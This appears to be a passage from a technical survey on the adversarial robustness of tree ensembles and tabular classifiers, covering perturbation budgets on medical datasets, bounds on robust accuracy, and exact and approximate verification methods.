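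The choice of attack also matters on data this small. Against the robust diabetes tree, an attack that searches greedily for a nearby leaf found perturbations averaging 0.397, almost twice the true minimum average of 0.203.

As with covtype, the average perturbation sets an upper limit on robust accuracy at the training budget of 0.2. If the attacked records are typical of the test set, the robust diabetes ensemble's robust accuracy is at most about 45%, which is 20 points below the constant model, which always predicts "no diabetes". The robust ensemble is still much harder to fool than the ordinary one, whose limit is 18%.

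### The diabetes budget in glucose, weight and years

The ranges of the diabetes features show how much a budget of 0.2 can change each one. The last column of this table gives the equivalent changes for 0.047, the average perturbation that fooled the ordinary ensemble.

| Column | Range in the data | Change allowed by ε = 0.2 | Change allowed by ε = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mg/dl | 0 to 199 | 39.8 | 9.4 |
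| Blood pressure, mm Hg | 0 to 122 | 24.4 | 5.7 |
| Body mass index | 0 to 67.1 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Age, years | 21 to 81 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

In this dataset, a zero in the glucose, blood pressure or body mass index (BMI) column means that the value is missing, but the scaling treats it as a measurement. The lowest real values are 44 for glucose and 18.2 for BMI. Without the zeros, a budget of 0.2 would allow changes of 31 glucose units and 9.8 BMI points. Including the zeros makes the allowed changes 28% larger for glucose and 37% larger for BMI.

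The glucose column gives blood sugar two hours after the patient drinks a sugar solution. Doctors usually regard a result below 140 as normal and one of 200 or more as diabetes. A change of 40 can move a woman from 120 to 160, out of the normal range, or from 165 to 205, into the diabetic range. At the same time, the attacker can add 12 years of age and 13 BMI points, which is about 34 kilograms for a woman 1.60 metres tall.

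Whether the true label stays the same depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a mistake in the record, the woman's label has not changed. But the budget then allows for a laboratory error of 40 units, a weighing error of 34 kilograms and a birth date wrong by 12 years, all in the same record and in the direction that most increases the model's error. If the perturbation represents a real difference between patients, it describes an older, heavier woman with higher blood sugar, whose risk of diabetes is higher, so it would be appropriate for the model's prediction to change.

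The perturbations that fooled the ordinary ensemble are more realistic. On average, an attacker needed to change glucose by no more than 9 units, BMI by no more than 3 points and age by no more than 3 years, and a 9-unit change in a blood test is plausible. The experiment therefore found a real weakness in ordinary trees, but its training budget was just over four times the average change needed to expose it.

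### Breast-cancer grades and the sample number

The breast-cancer grades run from 1 to 10, with higher grades for more abnormal cells. After scaling, neighbouring grades are 1/9 apart, so a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 2.7 grades. Valid grades are whole numbers, so a valid record can move by at most two. As with the coded categories in Adult, a value can cross a tree's threshold before it reaches the next valid grade. Raising a grade of 4 by 2.7 gives 6.7, which is past the threshold at 6.5, so the tree treats the sample as if it had a grade of 7.

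Robust accuracy also changes in steps as the budget grows. If every threshold lies halfway between neighbouring grades, the distance from a grade to a threshold must be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 grades and so on, which scales to 0.056, 0.167, 0.278 and 0.389. A model that uses only the grades then has the same robust accuracy at 0.28 as at 0.38, so reporting results for both 0.30 and 0.35 adds no information. If the evaluator accepts only whole grades, the steps fall at 0.111, 0.222 and 0.333 instead. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can therefore cross a threshold 2.5 grades away under the usual rule, which allows fractional grades, but not under the stricter one.

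Chen and colleagues list ten features for this dataset, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* has only nine graded features, plus a sample code number that the repository classes as an identifier. The extra feature is almost certainly that number. The mldata copy, *breast-cancer* (2010), has the same 683 records and ten features, with the sample number in the first feature column and the grades after it.

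A sample number is unrelated to whether cells are malignant, yet it could affect the results. The numbers run from about 60,000 to 13.5 million, but nearly all are below 1.4 million, so scaling puts those in the lowest tenth of the range. If an ordinary tree split on this column, many records would be so close to the threshold that a tiny perturbation would push them across it. Robust training would avoid the split, because at ε = 0.3 almost every record would be in the split's ambiguity set. Some of the gain from robust training on this dataset could therefore come from ignoring a meaningless column. Repeating the experiment without the column would show whether it does.

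A budget of 0.3 is generous as a model of human error. Two readers might well differ by a grade or two on one feature, but the budget lets all nine grades be wrong by 2.7 in the worst direction. The robust ensemble still had an accuracy of 97.8%, and fooling it took an average change of about 3.7 grades. Benign and malignant samples are evidently far enough apart for a model to tolerate large perturbations. The diabetes results do not suggest the same for that dataset.

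### The ceiling on robust accuracy

Two patients' perturbation balls overlap when their records differ by no more than 2ε in every feature. If the patients have different labels, a robust model would have to predict both "diabetes" and "no diabetes" at every point in the overlap. This is impossible, so every model, however it was trained, must fail on at least one of the two patients.

A dataset of four women with one feature, scaled glucose, is enough to show the effect. Anna (0.30) and Beth (0.45) are healthy, while Carol (0.60) and Dora (0.90) have diabetes.

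| Budget | Pairs with different labels and overlapping balls | Fewest possible errors | Ceiling on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | Beth–Carol | 1 | 75% |
| 0.20 | Beth–Carol, Anna–Carol | 1 | 75% |
| 0.25 | Beth–Carol, Anna–Carol, Beth–Dora | 2 | 50% |

At ε = 0.20, there are two conflicts but only one unavoidable error, because both conflicts involve Carol. A model that predicts diabetes above 0.68 gets Carol wrong but classifies the other three correctly throughout their balls. At ε = 0.25, Anna conflicts with Carol, and Beth conflicts with Dora. These pairs don't overlap, so the model must make at least one error in each. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, which a constant model also achieves.

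Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into a method for any dataset with two classes. They draw a graph with the records of one class on each side and a line between any two records whose balls overlap. A matching is a set of lines in which no record appears twice, and standard algorithms find the largest one quickly. By a theorem of the mathematician Dénes Kőnig, the number of lines in it equals the smallest number of records that one would have to remove to eliminate every conflict. Therefore

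ceiling(ε) = 1 − (number of pairs in the largest matching) / (number of records)

A model reaches this ceiling on the sample if it assigns the correct label throughout the ball around every remaining record. The calculation requires no trained model, whereas Gerlach and colleagues fitted each budget to the weaknesses of one forest.

Vos and Verwer use the ceiling to choose budgets. The attacker has no effect on the learning problem if ε is too small, and if it is too large, the best possible model is a constant one that always predicts the larger class. The budget at which this happens varies greatly between datasets. In their calculations, a budget of 0.1 did not lower the ceiling at all for cylinder-bands, a dataset on printing faults, but lowered it to the level of the constant model for blood-transfusion, a dataset on blood donors. For each dataset, they chose three budgets that put the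 ceiling at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range. If the ceiling ran from 100% down to 65%, as in the diabetes data, those budgets would correspond to ceilings of about 74%, 83% and 91%.

Practical models can come close to these limits. Vos and Verwer also formulated robust tree training as an optimisation problem, in which a solver chooses the features and thresholds and counts an error whenever a record's ball reaches a leaf with the wrong label. For small trees, the solver could prove that no better tree of the same depth existed. In some cases, optimal trees with only one or two levels scored as high on the training data as the ceiling allowed. A better training method could not raise a low score in those cases, because the score would reflect the dataset and the budget.

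For diabetes, a rough estimate puts the ceiling on robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 close to 65%. Two women's balls overlap if they differ by at most 80 glucose units, 27 BMI points, 24 years of age and similar amounts in the other columns. The permitted difference is at least two standard deviations in each of the eight columns. If the columns were independent and had bell-shaped distributions, about half of all pairs of women would be that close together. A typical woman with diabetes would then have a ball that overlaps those of around 250 women without it, so a matching could probably pair nearly all of the 268 women with diabetes with women who don't have it. The best possible model would do little better than a constant one. An exact calculation on the 768 records takes very little computing time and would be worth doing before training a model at this budget.

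The breast-cancer ceiling, like the robust accuracy of the trees, falls in steps. At ε = 0.3, each sample can move by 2.7 grades towards the other, so two samples conflict if none of their grades differ by more than 5. (The sample number rarely prevents a conflict, because almost all the numbers are close together.) If only whole grades count, each sample can move by two, and they conflict only if no grade differs by more than 4. Two samples whose largest difference is 5 grades therefore conflict only at points with fractional grades, which a pathologist could not record.

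### How far apart the classes are

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the same kind of limit for whole probability distributions. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In their version, moving an example of one class onto an example of the other costs 0 if the two balls overlap and 1 if they do not. If the classes are equally common and the lowest average cost is C, the lowest possible error of any classifier is

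lowest error = (1 − C) / 2

For the four women at ε = 0.20, the minimum-cost plan pairs Beth with Carol at a cost of 0 and Anna with Dora at a cost of 1. The average cost is ½ and the lowest error is 25%, which matches the 75% ceiling. For a finite dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the distance between every pair of examples from different classes, set a pair's cost to 1 if its distance exceeds 2ε, and find the minimum-cost matching. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach with bounds that use the geometry of high-dimensional data.

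Bhagoji and colleagues found the l-infinity limit nearly irrelevant when they applied the method to images. They used two of the ten classes in each dataset, and the lowest possible error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget, every ball contains the centre of the feature space, so all balls overlap and the highest possible accuracy is the share of the larger class. This is true of any dataset with features scaled from 0 to 1, including medical data. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error rose above zero only after 0.2, while existing defences had worked only up to about 0.1.

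In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes in four image datasets by finding the distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label. Half of the smallest such distance is the budget at which the balls around two images with different labels first touch.

| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which balls first touch |
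|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy example. Restricted ImageNet contains a few similar duplicates and noisy images. Apart from these images, no two balls overlap at the usual budgets, so the ceiling on these samples is 100%. Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes themselves are this far apart, assigning each point to the nearest class gives a perfectly robust classifier.

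A robust classifier can exist even when no one can train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve, but every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The ceiling can therefore show that a budget is too large, but even a high ceiling doesn't show that the budget is achievable. Better training could still improve poor robust accuracy on the image benchmarks, but there is probably almost no room for improvement on diabetes at ε = 0.2.

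### Ball volume and the number of features

The image datasets have hundreds or thousands of features, and the diabetes table has eight. It is tempting to conclude that few features are the problem in themselves, and a calculation of volume seems to support this. In a feature space scaled from 0 to 1, a ball that does not extend past the edges fills a share of the space equal to

volume = (2ε)^d

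where d is the number of features. At ε = 0.3, the ball fills 36% of the space with two features but only 0.6% with ten. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the share is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In a table with two columns, then, the attacker can reach more than a third of all possible records.

But volume is a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. If someone adds a column to the breast-cancer table that holds the same number for every sample, and the model ignores it, the volume of each ball at ε = 0.3 falls by 40%, but every attack that worked before still works. Real records also occupy only a small part of the space. In the diabetes table, a ball at ε = 0.2 fills less than 0.1% of the space, but by the estimate above, it overlaps with the balls of about half of the other women, because most of the women are near the middle of every range.

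A better argument uses the l-infinity distance between two records, which is their largest difference in any one feature. Adding a feature can increase this distance but never reduce it. Two women with similar glucose and BMI may differ by more than 2ε in a new blood test, in which case their ε-balls no longer overlap. At a fixed ε, extra features can therefore only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged. Having few features is a disadvantage in this respect, because each pair of records has fewer chances to be far apart. A feature helps only if it separates records by more than 2ε, so the useless extra column changes nothing.

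### How extra features can help the attacker

For a particular model, more features can also make attacks easier. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed for images, small shifts in many features add up in a linear model's score, whose sign decides the class. For d features with weights w₁ to w_d:

largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The minimal adversarial perturbation is therefore the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This sum tends to grow as features are added, so the minimal perturbation shrinks unless the score grows at least as fast.

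If a record's score of 0.3 comes from one feature with a weight of 1, the minimal perturbation is 0.3. Adding nine features with weights of 0.1 that leave the record's score unchanged raises the sum of the absolute weights to 1.9 and lowers the minimal perturbation to 0.16. If the nine new features instead each had a weight of 1 and each added 0.3 to the score, the score would be 3, the absolute weights would sum to 10, and the minimal perturbation would still be 0.3. Extra features therefore help the attacker only if they are less informative than the first one.

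A formula from Bhagoji and colleagues shows the same thing for the best possible classifier. Suppose each of d independent features averages +m in one class and −m in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If ε is less than m, the lowest possible error under attack is

lowest error = Q(√d × (m − ε))

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If ε is m or more, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same average, and the error is 50%. For m = 0.5, the formula gives:

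| Features | Lowest error without an attack | Lowest error at ε = 0.2 | Lowest error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| 10 | 6% | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% |

Extra features make robust classification much easier at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.5 a hundred features are no better than two. In this model, whether robust classification is possible depends only on how large the budget is relative to the information in each feature, and the number of features matters only when it is possible.

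Unlike linear models, trees use only the features they split on. A tree of depth 5 compares a record with at most five thresholds, whether the table has eight columns or 800. An extra column helps the attacker only if some tree in the ensemble uses it.

### TabPFN with 5, 15 and 25 features

An experiment with TabPFN appears to show that more features make a model more vulnerable. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. Given a new table's labelled records and an unlabelled one, it predicts the missing label without further training. In *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, Scholten (2026) tested it on six artificial datasets, two each with 5, 15 and 25 features. The thesis considers only numerical data and places no restrictions on valid values, so it avoids the difficulties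 with categories.

Scholten standardised the features, so ε is measured in standard deviations. For each test record, Scholten used a binary search between 0 and 4 to look for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. One attack took a single step in the direction that most increased the model's error. The other, projected gradient descent (PGD), took several smaller steps from several random starting points. Under PGD, TabPFN failed at smaller budgets as the number of features rose. The single-step attack showed no consistent trend and often missed errors that PGD found.

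Scholten attributes the trend to the larger space of perturbations in higher dimensions, but the way the datasets were generated may also explain it. The scikit-learn generator used here always places the centres of the two classes 4 units apart in each feature where they differ, while the typical spread of a feature within each class grows with the number of features d, roughly as √(d/3). After standardisation, the centres are about 1.7 standard deviations apart in such a feature when there are 5 features, 1.3 when there are 15 and 1.1 when there are 25. The same ε therefore covers a larger share of the gap between the classes in datasets with more features. To isolate the effect of dimension, an experimenter would need to keep the standardised gap constant while adding features.

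The thesis's results on real data also cast doubt on the attacks themselves. It uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* dataset, which has 569 records and 30 continuous features computed from digitised images of cell nuclei. Chen and colleagues used the Original dataset, which has nine grades. At ε = 0.25, a direct PGD attack on TabPFN succeeded on 12 of 142 test records. An attack on a linear support vector machine succeeded on 49, and TabPFN also misclassified about 45 of the resulting perturbed records. The direct attack had therefore missed most of the errors within the budget. A curve based on such an attack partly reflects how well the attack works, which may also change with the number of features.

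Scholten's results for logistic regression, another linear model, avoid this problem because the single-step attack on it is optimal. This table shows the share of test records whose predictions the attacker changed from right to wrong at ε = 0.25.

| Dataset | Features | Test records turned from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Haberman's Survival | 3 | 1% |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic | 30 | 27% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 75% |
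| Spambase | 57 | 72% |
| Connectionist Bench | 60 | 73% |

Vulnerability rises only loosely with the number of features. Wisconsin Diagnostic and Ionosphere have almost the same number, 30 and 34, but very different results, and vulnerability does not increase from Ionosphere to Connectionist Bench, which has nearly twice as many features. The result for Haberman's Survival, a small dataset on breast cancer patients after surgery, is misleading. Logistic regression classified about 71% of its test records correctly, slightly less than the 74% of patients in the larger class. The model probably gave nearly everyone the same prediction, which would make it hard to attack for the same reason as a constant model.

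### Separating dimension from budget size

The exact attacks by Chen and colleagues allow a similar comparison for tree ensembles. These are the results for their ordinary ensembles, beside the budgets they chose for robust training.

| Dataset | Features | Average minimal perturbation | Training budget | Budget divided by perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod-rna | 8 | 0.034 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.047 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
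| Breast-cancer | 10 | 0.201 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 0.064 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The number of features does not predict how easy a model is to fool. The breast-cancer dataset has only two more features than diabetes, but its average minimal perturbation is four times as large. The MNIST model has 784 features, yet its average minimal perturbation is closer to that of diabetes than to that of breast-cancer.

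The last column fits the results of robust training on the three small datasets better. On breast-cancer, where the budget was 1.5 times the average minimal perturbation, robust training did not reduce accuracy, and it raised the average minimal perturbation above the budget. On cod-rna, a set of RNA sequences with the same number of features as diabetes, the budget was 5.9 times the average minimal perturbation. Robust training lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 88.0%, and the robust ensemble's average minimal perturbation was only 0.054, so its robust accuracy at 0.2 can be at most about 24%.

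This ratio alone doesn't determine whether robust training can succeed. On MNIST the ratio was 4.7, yet robust training raised the average minimal perturbation from 0.064 to 0.315 while accuracy stayed above 99%. This improvement was possible because the classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels are always at least 0.737 apart. The large number of pixels contributes to this separation, since a large difference in any one pixel is enough to keep two images apart.

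Dimension therefore has an indirect effect. Records in a table with few columns have fewer ways to differ, so the table's ceiling tends to fall at a smaller budget than an image dataset's. An evaluator can compensate by choosing a smaller budget. At ε = 0.02, the diabetes budget would be 4 glucose units, 1.3 BMI points and just over a year of age. By the same rough estimate as before, hardly any women with different labels would then have overlapping balls, and having only eight features would not prevent a meaningful test of robustness.

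## Verifying boosted trees: how the number of features affects running time

The number of features also affects how long verification takes. Verifying an ensemble mostly involves finding which leaves of different trees are compatible, because two leaves may require contradictory values of the same feature.

Suppose the lender now scores applicants with three boosted trees, A, B and C, and approves anyone whose scores add up to zero or more. Each row of this table describes a leaf and the values that lead to it.

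| Leaf | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 or less | Any | −2 |
| A2 | Above 0.50 | 0.25 or less | +3 |
| A3 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.25 | −1 |
| B1 | 0.45 or less | Any | +1 |
| B2 | Above 0.45 | Any | −3 |
| C1 | Any | 0.15 or less | +4 |
| C2 | Any | Above 0.15, up to 0.35 | −1 |
| C3 | Any | Above 0.35 | −2 |

The refused applicant, with income 0.42 and debt 0.30, reaches A1, B1 and C2 and scores −2. The best leaves of the three trees add up to +8, but no applicant can reach all three, because A2 requires an income above 0.50 and B1 requires an income of 0.45 or less.

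### The exact method

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the minimal adversarial perturbation by writing the whole ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. Each distinct test in the trees gets a variable p, which is 1 if the perturbed record passes the test and 0 otherwise. The example has five tests: income at most 0.45 or 0.50, and debt at most 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the record reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. A final variable, b, is the l-infinity size of the perturbation, which the solver minimizes.

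Constraints keep these variables consistent with each other. In the example, they include:

p(income ≤ 0.45) ≤ p(income ≤ 0.50)

A1 + A2 + A3 = 1

A1 = p(income ≤ 0.50)

A2 ≤ p(debt ≤ 0.25) ≤ 1 − A3

−2·A1 + 3·A2 − A3 + B1 − 3·B2 + 4·C1 − C2 − 2·C3 ≥ 0

The first line rules out an income that is both below 0.45 and above 0.50. The next three lines ensure that the record reaches only the correct leaf of tree A. The last line requires the model to approve the application. The program also needs one constraint per feature to connect the tests to b. The tests determine which interval a feature lies in, so the smallest change that moves the applicant into that interval is a known number, and b must be at least that large.

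For this applicant, the smallest possible b is 0.15. Lowering debt to 0.15 and leaving income alone reaches A1, B1 and C1, which add up to +3.

A solver fixes the 0/1 variables one at a time and abandons a branch when it cannot improve on the best solution so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of tests. Running time also depends on how the tests are spread over the features. Five unrelated tests have 32 possible outcomes, but two tests on income and three on debt have only 3 × 4 = 12 consistent outcomes. With 100 tests, there are 2,601 consistent outcomes if the tests are split equally between two features, about 26 billion if they are split equally among ten, and about 10³⁰ if each test uses a different feature.

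The number of features alone is a poor predictor of running time, however. Kantchelian and colleagues trained two 1,000-tree models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s using the same 784 pixels. For the ordinary model, the solver found the exact answer for all 100 test digits. It was still searching after a day on the other model, which had slightly deeper trees and whose training included millions of adversarial examples.

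### Leaves as overlapping boxes

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen and colleagues turned the same problem into one about overlapping boxes. For each feature, the values that lead to a leaf form an interval, so every leaf is a box. A2, for example, is the box with income above 0.50 and debt up to 0.25.

Their verifier starts from a fixed budget and discards every leaf whose box lies outside the perturbation ball. At ε = 0.1, the applicant's income can range from 0.32 to 0.52 and debt from 0.20 to 0.40. C1 requires a debt of 0.15 or less, so the verifier discards it, leaving seven leaves. It then joins any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. An attack is a clique (a set of leaves that are all joined to one another) with one leaf from each tree and scores that add up to approval.

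Checking the leaves in pairs is enough because they are boxes. If every pair in a group of intervals on a line overlaps, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so all the intervals share a point. The same argument applies to each feature separately, so boxes also share a point if every pair overlaps. Discs lack this property, since three can overlap in pairs and still leave a gap in the middle. The perturbation ball is also a box, so if it overlaps every leaf, the common point can lie inside it.

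The seven remaining leaves give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, of which seven are cliques:

| Leaf of tree A | Compatible leaves of B | Compatible leaves of C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1, B2 | C2, C3 | −2 |
| A2 | B2 | C2 | −1 |
| A3 | B2 | C2, C3 | −5 |

Every total is negative, which proves that no perturbation within a budget of 0.1 gets this applicant approved.

### Theorem 1: trees, leaves and features

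For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the time for exact verification as

time = min { O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) }

The O means that the formula describes growth and leaves out constant factors. The nᴷ counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The (2Kn)ᵈ is roughly the number of cells in the grid formed by the edges of all the boxes, because each of the Kn leaves has two edges per feature, so at most 2Kn edges cut each axis. All the records in a cell reach the same leaves, so a verifier never needs to consider more combinations of leaves than there are cells.

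Twenty trees with 32 leaves each, the maximum size of the diabetes model, give 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to choose one leaf from each tree. With two features, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 1.6 million, and with the eight features of the diabetes data it is about 7 × 10²⁴. With ten or more features it exceeds 32²⁰, so adding features no longer raises the bound.

The breast-cancer model has only four trees with at most 64 leaves each, so there are never more than 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of leaves. With two features, the grid would have only about 260,000 cells, but with three or more, the limit of 17 million applies. The model is easy to verify because it has so few trees, and although the dataset has ten features, even a thousand would not raise this limit.

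The theorem also helps explain why the general problem is so hard. Kantchelian and colleagues proved it NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables. Their translation turns every clause into a small tree and every variable into a feature, so a larger 3-SAT problem needs more features as well as more trees. This source of difficulty disappears if d stays fixed, because (2Kn)ᵈ then grows only as a power of the ensemble's size.

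These are worst-case limits, and real models are usually far easier to verify. The exact method takes about 0.06 seconds per record on the diabetes model, although the theorem's limit is 7 × 10²⁴ steps.

### A faster bound by merging trees

Listing every clique is still too slow for an ensemble with hundreds of trees, so Chen and colleagues also developed an approximation. The crudest version adds up the highest-valued remaining leaf of each tree without checking whether these leaves are compatible. For the applicant at ε = 0.1, they are A2, B1 and C2, with a total of +3. The true maximum cannot be higher than this sum, so a negative sum would have proved the applicant robust, but a positive sum does not establish whether the applicant is robust.

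To tighten the bound, the verifier merges trees in small groups. For each group, it lists the compatible combinations of leaves, replaces each combination with the box its leaves share, and gives that box the sum of their scores. Merging A and B leaves four combinations, with scores of −1, −5, 0 and −4. Adding the highest of these to the highest leaf score in C gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is enough for a proof.

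The grouping affects the bound. If the verifier merges B and C first, it misses the conflict between A2 and B1, and the bound stays at +3. It can then merge the groups, level by level, until one group contains every tree and the bound is exact. Each level can take much more time and memory than the one before, so in practice the verifier stops early. It repeats the check at different budgets in a ten-step binary search to find a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation.

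Chen and colleagues compared this approximation with the exact method on nine boosted models. The speed-up is the exact method's time divided by the approximation's. Bound quality is the average lower bound divided by the average exact value, so 1 is perfect. The exact method was so slow on four of the datasets that they ran it on 50 records instead of 500.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Maximum depth | Exact time per record | Approximate time | Speed-up | Bound quality |
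|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| Breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 12 | 0.99 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 8 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 46 | 0.87 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 3,163 | 0.79 |
| Covtype | 54 | 80 | 8 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 105 | 0.79 |
| Webspam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 117 | 0.66 |
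| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 39 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 8 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 71 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 8 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 97 | 0.86 |

The speed-ups measure how much faster it is to compute a cautious estimate than an exact answer. On webspam, the approximation was 117 times as fast, but its estimate was on average only two-thirds of the true robustness. Using more information about which leaves are compatible can improve the estimate but increase the running time. On HIGGS, a refinement that also checks compatibility between neighbouring groups raised the quality from 0.79 to 0.82 and the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

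### Model size and number of features

The two smallest speed-ups are on the two datasets with the fewest features, but a verifier can still have a large advantage on a narrow table. HIGGS has only 28 features, yet its speed-up is more than 30 times that of either dataset with ten classes and 784 pixels.

Model size explains the exact times much better than the number of features does. A tree of depth 8, for example, has at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves, and multiplying the maximum per tree by the number of trees gives the maximum for the ensemble. That maximum is 256 for breast-cancer, 640 for diabetes, 15,360 for ijcnn1 and 76,800 for HIGGS. Across the nine models, its rank correlation with exact time is 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the number of features. The only clear exception is covtype, which took longer than the slightly larger webspam model. Covtype has seven classes, and a full check has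 to consider each wrong class in turn.

Nine datasets are not enough to fully separate the effect of feature count from that of model size, because the datasets with the fewest features also had the smallest models. Diabetes and breast-cancer have only 614 and 546 training records, so there is little reason to train hundreds of deep trees on them. They are poor tests of speed because the exact method already finishes in less than a tenth of a second.

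Experiments that keep the features fixed and change the model support the same conclusion. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends large-spread ensembles to boosting. Its 2024 scalability experiment used only Fashion-MNIST and varied the number of trees. The large-spread boosted models went from being about 10 times faster to verify to more than 400 times faster at 125 trees. Gerlach and colleagues found that using a tenth of the trees in a random forest made their search for a budget between 10 and over 1,000 times faster, depending on the dataset.

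Verification time also depends on how the model was trained. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary Fashion-MNIST model with a robustly trained one that had the same number of trees and maximum depth, the exact verification time rose from 19 to 41 minutes. On diabetes, it fell from 0.061 to 0.034 seconds.

### Movable features as the effective dimension

Theorem 1 uses the total number of features, but the construction behind it supports a smaller number, because the verifier only has to consider movable features, which are those that can cross a split threshold within the budget.

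At ε = 0.04, the applicant's debt ranges from 0.26 to 0.34, which includes none of the debt thresholds (0.15, 0.25 and 0.35). A leaf's interval can begin or end only at a threshold, so every leaf the verifier keeps must accept all debts in this range, and debt can never make two of these leaves incompatible. Income ranges from 0.38 to 0.46 and can still cross the threshold at 0.45. The verifier therefore needs only income to check whether the remaining leaves are compatible, although the table has two features.

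The same reasoning applies to any ensemble. If a feature is not movable, every surviving leaf covers that feature's whole range within the ball, so the verifier can delete the feature from every box without changing which leaves are joined. The d in the theorem can therefore be the number of movable features for the given record and budget. This is an inference from Chen and colleagues' construction, and their experiments do not test it separately.

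A table with many 0/1 columns can thus be low-dimensional for the verifier. With thresholds at 0.5 on the 0/1 columns, a budget below 0.5 can push only covtype's ten measurements across a threshold. The average minimal perturbation for the ordinary covtype model was 0.028, far below that limit, so d is at most 10 instead of 54 at the budgets that matter.

For a two-class model with 80 trees of 256 leaves each, the theorem's upper limit on running time is about 10¹⁹³ if d is 54 and about 10⁴⁶ if d is 10. Both limits are far above any practical running time, but the difference between them shows how misleading the column count can be.

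Adult is a more extreme case. At Gerlach and colleagues' budget of 0.0033, with thresholds midway between recorded values, at most three features are movable, however many columns the table has. The same may be true of MNIST, to a lesser degree. An average perturbation of 0.011 was enough to fool the ordinary model, and at that budget a pixel is movable only if one of the model's thresholds lies within 0.011 of its brightness.

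When the budget passes 0.5, covtype's d can jump from 10 to 54. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to exclude the impossible combinations of categories from the exact method with one extra constraint. If a category has m columns and pᵢ is 1 when column i is below 0.5, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = m − 1

forces exactly one column to be active. Chen and colleagues' verifier has no such constraint, but it accepts any box, including one with a different range for each feature. An evaluator could therefore fix one valid pair of wilderness area and soil type, allow small errors in the ten measurements, and verify that box. Doing this for all 160 pairs would cover every change of category together with every small measurement error, and none of the 160 problems would have more than ten movable features.

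Counting movable features takes little compute. For each test record, the evaluator checks which features have a threshold between xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε, and a sorted list of thresholds makes each check almost instantaneous. The average count helps explain the results of a timing experiment better than the total number of features does. A movable feature can still be irrelevant to most successful attacks, so *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) restricts the search to features that earlier attacks often changed.

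### Later verifiers

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) introduced Veritas, a verifier that builds a clique one tree at a time. At each step, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible score in each remaining tree, and continues with the partial clique that has the highest total. For the applicant at ε = 0.1, starting with A1, A2 or A3 gives upper bounds of −2, −1 and −5. All are negative, so the proof is complete after one step. In the worst case, the time still grows as nᴷ, but Veritas can stop at any point and return the best bound so far.

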